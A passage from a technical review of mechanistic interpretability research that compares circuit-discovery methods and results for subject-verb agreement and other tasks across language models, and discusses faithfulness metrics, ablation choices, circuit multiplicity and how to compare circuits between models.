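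In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends to whatever the task involves, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect-object task. Pythia-1b's first MLP block, which Yao and colleagues left out of their agreement circuit, is probably a similar case.

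RelP's 5.4-point gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it is 13 to 14 points. It is close to zero in the other three.

Neuron circuits vary widely in size, and Li and Subramani don't match them for size when they compare tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions has only 173 neurons, while the other five average about 2,570. Removing this smaller circuit still lowered the model's accuracy on these questions by at least 55%, while removing another task's circuit lowered it by about 30%, so size can't explain the difference.

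The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. Chance alone would produce almost no reuse, because a neuron with a 10% chance of being selected in each example would almost never be selected in half of 1,000 examples. The top 10% also contains more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably have tiny effects and are selected more or less at random.

A stricter cutoff should then raise reuse, and the circuit sizes in Gemma 2 2B suggest that it does for some tasks. For addition, reuse can be at most 4% when each example's circuit is the top 10% of neurons, and at most 15% when it is the top 1%. For the hard science questions, the limit rises only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Noise therefore explains only some of the inconsistency.

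### When the shared units encode the template

Indirect objects are an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing the task circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this using SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared across examples again had no effect, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

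If 1,000 agreement prompts share a template, the units that recur most reliably across them may have nothing to do with agreement, in which case requiring consistency would favour the wrong units.

SAE features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's normal accuracy. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

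None of the six tasks is grammatical, so it's unclear how far the results apply to agreement. Yao and colleagues' circuit of 18 neurons and one head worked on several sentence types, which suggests that circuits for agreement may be more consistent across examples than those for addition or science questions. Counting how many agreement sentences each neuron ranks highly on would test this.

A specificity test on grammar would also need to account for which concepts are closely related. The two sets of science questions had overlapping neuron circuits, as one would expect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example from Llama-3.1-8B. Altering the neurons it assigned to Chinese alone raised the model's error (negative log-likelihood) on Chinese text by only 0.01, while altering those it assigned jointly to Chinese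 and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

A test designed to find separate neurons for each language would have missed the neurons that languages share. Similarly, removing a circuit for "that chair" should impair the model on "those chairs", and this damage shouldn't count against the circuit.

### Two methods, two circuits

For the same model and task, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped much more, with an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the component circuits more than changing the task did. This isn't true of neurons, because the neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap.

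Some of the disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani applied the methods. They calculated RelP scores at the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean value (denoising). EAP-IG averages over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Denoising and noising can pick out different units even with exact patching, so running RelP at both the corrupted and clean prompts would show how much the direction of patching matters.

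Comparing an EAP-IG circuit from one model with a RelP circuit from another would show differences even if the models worked identically. A faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the problem. On MIB, the two methods' circuits for Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on distance from the full model's behaviour.

### Grammar compared with reasoning and facts

Hanna and colleagues included grammar in a comparison of this kind. They asked whether models separate "formal" language skills, which produce well-formed text, from "functional" ones, which use language to reason or recall facts. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

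| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Indirect objects |
| "He" or "she" after a gendered noun | Tracking which object is in which box |
| "Never" or "ever" | Recalling an object's colour |
| Plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults") | Choosing a later year |
| Categories ("Roses are a type of flower") | Naming a country's capital |

For each task, they used EAP-IG to rank connections between components, then kept the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. The agreement circuit was the smallest of these, with 0.71% of the model's connections on average.

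The overlap between circuits gave little support for a separate grammar circuit. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but differences in circuit size limit how high the index can go. The circuit for recalling colours has 3% of the connections, so its index with the agreement circuit cannot exceed about 0.24.

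Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". This backbone resembles the shared components that Li and Subramani found. Excluding the connections common to all tasks at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10.

They also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which type the circuit came from. When they clustered the tasks by these scores, the five formal tasks formed one group. The division was clearer with circuits of components or MLP output dimensions than with circuits of connections.

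These results suggest that grammatical tasks have something in common that reasoning tasks lack, but the effect is small. A typical formal circuit restores only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. Testing random circuits that include the MLP backbone would show how much of that tenth is due to the backbone. Keeping only the agreement circuit also doesn't show what the model would lose without that circuit.

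Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, measured damage to grammar as a whole rather than to individual concepts. In each layer, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons whose values before the non-linear function were distributed least like a bell curve, then set only the negative values to zero. This made three models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text and greatly reduced their grammatical accuracy on BLiMP and a second set of minimal pairs. Doing the same to a random 1% of neurons had little effect.

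For a second control, they altered enough of the most bell-shaped neurons to make the model as bad at predicting text as altering the original 1% did. In Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 40% of the neurons. Grammar stayed largely intact, but the error rate on eight tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge rose by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the original 1%. TruthfulQA was the only test that didn't fit this pattern.

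Each intervention therefore did more harm in a different area. This double dissociation rules out the explanation that any damage would harm grammar more than other abilities. But Llama's extra errors were concentrated on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation. Many minimal pairs depend on such words, so the selected neurons might help with common function words in general rather than with grammatical rules.

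### Removing Wilam's concept circuits

Wilam tested necessity only in Qwen on Python. The test set a concept's concept-only units to zero in one layer and measured the log-probability of a target token on prompts with the concept and on matching checker prompts. It then did the same with equally many random units. The table gives the change on concept prompts relative to checkers, in the layer where the effect was largest:

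| Concept | Units removed | Layer | Concept-only units | Random units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `Try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `While` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `Assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
| `FunctionDef` | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
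| `Break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

The largest effect, −0.054, means the target's probability fell by about 5% relative to the checkers ($e^{-0.054} \approx 0.947$). For example, a probability of 0.50 would become 0.47. Ablating Pythia-1b's agreement circuit lowered the log ratio between the two verbs by 2.72, about 50 times as much. However, that circuit spans many layers, and the measure is somewhat different.

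The results for random units weaken the evidence for the larger circuits. For `Try`, `While` and `Break`, random units raised or lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.07, about as much as the concept-only units did. The table gives one random value per concept and no range, so we can't tell whether −0.053 is unusual for 473 units. The results for `Import` and `Assert` are more convincing because the random effects were small.

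Choosing the layer with the largest effect also biases the comparison in the circuit's favour, since the largest of many noisy results is usually large even by chance. It would be fairer to choose the layer using half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half. The ablation had no measurable effect for concepts with fewer than about 20 concept-only units.

The way Wilam selects the units could also produce the result. By definition, concept-only units are more reliably active on concept prompts than on checkers. Setting them to zero will therefore tend to have a larger effect on concept prompts, even if the units have no role in the concept. Random units don't have this bias, so a better control would use units whose values differ by a similar amount between the two sets of prompts for some unrelated reason.

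Wilam calls the test a double dissociation, but it removes only one meaningful set of units. Getting a result like Kong and colleagues' would also require a second set whose removal harmed the checkers more, and the token-only units would be the obvious choice. The test also doesn't measure damage to other concepts, so removing the 473 units for `Try` might harm `While` just as much.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

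Wilam's other check used linear classifiers called probes. For an activation vector $x$, a probe calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for concept prompts and close to 0 for checkers. For the 24 Python constructs with keywords, the probes were 97.6% to 99.7% accurate in every one of Qwen's 28 layers.

High accuracy shows that the activations differ between the two sets of prompts, but not why. A probe could succeed by detecting the last token, which often differs between concept prompts and checkers. Near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers, before the model has done much processing, makes this plausible. Probes can also memorise their training prompts. A probe with 3,584 weights can usually separate 100 prompts perfectly even if their labels are random, so it needs testing on new prompts.

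Even a probe that detects the concept itself can't show that the model uses it. Suppose one direction in the activations records whether a keyword is inside quotation marks, but no later layer reads it. A probe would be right every time, and erasing the direction would leave the model's output unchanged. Brinkmann and colleagues found a milder case, in which some features had a strong effect on a classifier for grammatical properties but little effect on the text.

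The probes were still more than 97% accurate for concepts whose small circuits had no measurable effect. Wilam infers that the model represents these concepts in units below the threshold. Another explanation is that the probes detect a difference that the model doesn't use. Removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring the change in the next token would help decide between these explanations.

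Wilam also compared the probes with the circuits and found that concepts whose probes had similar directions tended to share concept-only units. The correlation was highest in layer 20, at 0.645 across 276 pairs of concepts. This suggests that the threshold picks up some of the same structure as the probes. The agreement doesn't show that either result is causal, because both describe activations and could reflect the same differences in wording.

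### Active on every prompt but important on few

Wilam's units in the dense models are active on every variation of a prompt, while the important neurons that Li and Subramani found rarely recur across examples. These findings can both be true because the first concerns activity and the second concerns causal contribution.

Two invented neurons show how a unit's estimated contribution, the change in its value times the gradient, can differ from its activity:

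| | Clean value | Corrupted value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, prompt 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron A, prompt 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron B, prompt 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron B, prompt 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are above 0.5 on both clean prompts, so a threshold would count them as perfectly consistent. Neuron A never contributes, because its value doesn't depend on what changes between the prompts. Neuron B contributes only on the first prompt, because nothing later in the network responds to it on the second.

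The studies also measure and select circuit components differently, which affects recurrence. Wilam measures MLP output dimensions at the last token and compares each with a fixed threshold. Li and Subramani add up each hidden neuron's contributions over all tokens and keep the top 10%, so a neuron can drop out of a circuit just because others scored higher.

Researchers could take both measurements on the same prompts. For example, they could score the 72 `Import` units by their contribution on each import statement. Units that rank highly on most statements would be good candidates for the concept's circuit, especially if removing them did little harm to `While` or `Try`. Researchers could leave out units that are always active but never contribute.

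## Whether there is a single circuit to find

Comparisons of circuits usually assume that a model has one circuit for each concept, so that two different circuits for subject–verb agreement mean two different mechanisms. But if a model has several ways to produce the right verb, two circuits may differ only because the search found a different one each time.

### Two heads that carry the same signal

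Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, both carry the plural signal to the verb, and that a later neuron caps their combined effect at 2. The preference for "are" is then min(A + B, 2). Head A responds slightly more to common nouns and head B to rare ones:

| Subject | A | B | Full model | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" (common) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| "sextants" (rare) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

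With a tolerance of 0.05, ACDC would keep only head A on common nouns, because removing A worsens the metric by 0.1 and removing B doesn't change it. On rare nouns it would keep only B. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, yet each preserves 95% of the preference on the nouns used to find the other, and the model processes both kinds of noun in the same way.

### Copying common and rare words

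*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for this situation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was copying. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and the model had to produce the target word next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and matched the bands for word length. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC three times per condition, sampling new words each time, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 runs).

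Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from repeated runs on one band, but only by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. Even repeated runs on the same band produced very different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.39 between two runs in the largest model. Someone who ran ACDC once on common words and once on rare ones would have found two very different circuits, and could easily have attributed the difference to word frequency.

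The circuits nevertheless worked on one another's inputs. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy in their own band and 86% in the others. The connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in that model. Including every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words, a difference that does not appear in the averages. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

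Another test is weaker than it looks. The researchers started with the core common to all five conditions and added connections that they describe as found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 on the others. But in all five models the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper reports that connections found in only one band contribute very little. The researchers therefore seem to have added everything in the circuit outside the core. If so, the test shows again that whole circuits work across bands.

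The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, this worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already encode the answer, and copying an encoded answer would change the output regardless of how the model had computed it.

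The one real effect of frequency was that the models converged on their final prediction later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61–72%). Vocabulary alone can therefore cause a difference in depth, which is another reason to give two models the same prompts before comparing their layers.

### The same test on agreement

The researchers repeated the main analyses on six-token prompts that call for "is" or "are", with a second noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They could match word length in only three bands, and the comparisons below use those. "Same band" is the average overlap between repeated runs:

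| Model | Copying, same band | Copying, different bands | Agreement, same band | Agreement, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

For agreement, changing the band altered the circuit about as much as rerunning the search. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different bands overlapped more than those from repeated runs. Circuits were on average 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate in their own band, depending on the model. Only the largest advantage, in Pythia-410m, was statistically significant after correction for testing five models. The connections found in at least three of five conditions, which numbered 28 to 367 depending on the model, again recovered nearly all of the accuracy.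 Rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger this time, and the difference in transfer between rare and common words was reversed in four of the five models.

Removing a circuit's connections and keeping all the others left at most 0.9% of the agreement prompts correct, so the model almost always picked the wrong one of the two verbs. The copying circuits were just as necessary. The toy network is therefore too simple, because removing head A there would still leave head B to perform the task. The circuits in Pythia are probably variants of one route, with some parts that the model needs and others that it can replace.

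### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged the lookup, so the two rules clearly depended on different parts of the model.

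In those six models, repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule got 58% of the other rule's prompts right, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms for choosing the right verb in a pretrained model might be much harder to tell apart.

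The main result has other limits. The copying test could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so it could not show whether two bands used a connection at different words. The test also could not detect a head that receives different signals in different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for names. All the results come from one family of models, and one wouldn't expect word frequency to change the rule for agreement.

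### Which connections stay intact

The measured accuracy of a circuit also depends on which connections keep their normal values during the test. An edge-level evaluation preserves only the connections that the method selected, while a source-level evaluation preserves every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection.

The layer-13 head in Pythia-1b that carries grammatical number has 19 outgoing connections in the graph that ACDC searched. Eighteen go to the heads and MLP blocks in the next two layers, and one goes to the output. If ACDC selects only the connection to the MLP block in layer 14, an edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 19.

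*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two measures on the core common to all conditions in the copying task. Source-level accuracy was 22 points higher than the other in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, at about 97% compared with 12%. A researcher using the source-level figure would conclude that this core was a nearly complete circuit.

Source-level evaluation is reasonable for a claim about components, such as that a certain head matters for agreement, but it can't support a claim about which connections matter. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already recommended testing a circuit of connections by ablating connections.

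### How ablation changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the best-known circuit, the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The score could rise above 100% or fall below zero depending on what replaced the ablated values, whether the test removed components or connections, and which tokens it applied to.

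A tiny transformer with a known program shows why no single score is the right one. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Replacing its values with those from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but setting them to zero destroys the position information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement, even though the program is the same.

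Agreement has the same ambiguity. If a head signals both that a verb is due and that it should be plural, zeroing the head removes both signals. Replacing its output with the value from "The key to the cabinet" removes only the plural signal. Zeroing therefore tests for a circuit that produces a plural verb, while replacement tests for one that chooses the plural once a verb is due.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They took pairs of circuits with the same number of connections and checked how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. In a separate test, they compared altered versions of a published circuit for choosing a later year. The worse version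 scored higher in 4% of pairs when they computed faithfulness with values from other prompts, and in 53% when they used zeros.

The 53% figure needs careful interpretation. Geng and colleagues always judged which circuit was worse by using values from other prompts, so part of the result is a disagreement between two kinds of ablation. This is still a serious problem for comparing models, since a zero-ablation circuit from one model and a replacement circuit from another might differ only because of the ablation method.

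High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains only one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from equal mixtures of two tasks and found that some were faithful to both, though in at least one mixture the circuit worked for only one task. Agreement prompts that mix nouns with pronouns could yield a single circuit that combines two mechanisms.

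### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which nobody can do in a language model. They trained the network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations. When they started from two possible algorithms instead, 159 ways of locating them in the network passed a strict test by intervention.

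As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models might therefore have fewer interpreted circuits, since they have to do far more with each unit. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits.

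The problem is probably smaller for grammar than these counts suggest. XOR has only four cases, so a perfect score is easy to get, while agreement circuits have to work on hundreds of sentences. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by one connection that doesn't affect the output. Still, the result shows that a perfect score is not enough to identify the circuit.

### Nearly separate circuits for agreement

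Repeating a search shows how much circuits vary by chance. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a mask over GPT-2's connections to find a small set that works with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

For several kinds of determiner–noun and anaphor agreement from BLiMP, this gave pairs of circuits with accuracies of 91% to 100% that shared only 5% to 8% of their connections. Across 20 searches per task, all the circuits had at most a few dozen connections in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a much larger common core, but it repeated a search without steering it away from earlier results. Its core may therefore include parts that ACDC tends to find but the model does not need.

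The two circuits in a pair are less independent than their low overlap suggests. For indirect objects, they contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes. Removing either circuit also reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, which wouldn't happen if the other circuit were a working backup.

Chen and colleagues traced much of the shared part to a path of three connections from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. This path alone gave the right name 87% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model barely affected accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they again found working circuits without the path.

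Training a mask might also assemble a working circuit out of parts that don't normally work together, since it can switch tens of thousands of connections on or off. Showing that a circuit works with the rest of the model set to zero therefore doesn't show that the model uses it on ordinary text.

### How much circuits vary from run to run

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary when the dataset is resampled. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and choosing a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 datasets from the original examples, with repetition allowed, and used each to extract a circuit.

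Circuits found by resampling the same examples with repetition had an average overlap of 0.56 across models and tasks. The average was 0.79 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts. It's odd that resampling the same examples caused more variation than generating new ones. Each resample leaves out about a third of the examples, which may explain part of this. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

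Some of the variation comes from the prompts themselves. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. A connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimating the effects with EAP, a cruder version of EAP-IG, increased the variation to more than the average size.

They then changed the method's settings while keeping the data fixed. In the instruction-tuned Llama, seven versions of the method gave agreement circuits that overlapped with a typical one by at least 0.53. For the other two tasks, the lowest overlaps were 0.07 and 0.09. The agreement circuits look more stable, but they had only 16 to 25 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, so they aren't much use for comparing mechanisms.

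*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many more settings at once. It ran 15,840 combinations, all taken from published software, on an indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Differences in size explain some of this low overlap, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But 27% of same-size pairs still differed in whether the task depended mainly on early, middle or late layers.

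Mahale also found that the circuits agreed in their behaviour about as often as expected by chance, and presents this as a reply to the claim that different circuits do the same thing. The two findings are compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one procedure and got interchangeable circuits, whereas Mahale used several procedures with different criteria. About half of Mahale's circuits were selected because removing them hurt the model's performance, and a circuit can meet that criterion without being able to work alone.

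### Does a circuit have to be unique?

Several of these researchers defend circuits despite the results. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as causally relevant, but as one of many ways the model can do the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation might only need to predict a model's behaviour or let people control it, and several explanations could do that equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition, because different descriptions serve different purposes.

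This defence works well for a single model. Yao and colleagues' circuit of 18 neurons and one head changes the verb in sentences that weren't used to find it, and that would still be true if another such circuit existed. The defence doesn't support the claim that two models have different mechanisms, though. If each model has many valid circuits, we would expect to find a different one in each even if the models were identical.

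Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two equally simple explanations that turn into each other when the network's parts are reordered, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Heads A and B would be such a case if they responded equally to all nouns. The paper adds that anyone who believes a network implements one particular algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

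### What a comparison between models needs

Before comparing two models, researchers need to know how much a circuit changes when they extract it again from the same model with new prompts. Suppose that a base model and its fine-tuned version, whose units share a numbering, each have an agreement circuit of 100 connections, and that the two circuits overlap by 0.4. For circuits of equal size $n$, a Jaccard index of $J$ means that they share

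$$s = \frac{2nJ}{1+J}$$

connections. With $J = 0.4$ this is 57. The meaning of that number depends on the repeats:

| Overlap of repeats within each model | Shared by repeats | Shared between models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| 0.45 | 62 | 57 | 5 |

In the first case, the circuits differ far more than the method's own noise can explain, so fine-tuning has changed which connections the search selects. In the second, the two models' circuits are nearly as similar as two circuits from one model, so the 0.4 is not evidence that the models differ. The second case is realistic, since repeated copying circuits overlapped by less than 0.5 in three of the five Pythia models.

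Comparing two models requires more than a few extractions from each. With three from each, there are only ten ways to divide the six circuits into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation between the models would have a p-value of 0.1. With five from each, there are 126 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also recommends at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more, based on the variation it measured. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

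Researchers should also use the same prompts, ablation, attribution method and rule for choosing circuit size in both models. The same rule can still produce circuits of different sizes, which limits their overlap, so researchers should compare them at equal sizes too. It may also help to train circuits to reproduce the model's whole output distribution rather than only the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues did this for indirect objects in GPT-2, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.34, compared with 0.06 when they trained masks to produce only the correct name.

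Comparing circuits across separately trained models also requires matching their units. Wrong matches lower the overlap between models but do not affect repeated extractions within each model. Applying the same matching to copies of one model trained from different random seeds would show how much overlap to expect when the architecture and training data are the same.

Even if two circuits differ in structure by well more than the noise, they may still use the same mechanism. Within one model, researchers can run each circuit on the other's prompts, as the Pythia study did. To run Qwen's circuit inside DeepSeek, they would first have to translate it, and the translation could cause a failure. A more direct test is to find an input on which the proposed mechanisms would give different answers. If one model takes the verb's number from the first noun in the sentence and another takes it from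 the grammatical subject, both will continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", but only the first should continue "In the garden, the keys" with "is".
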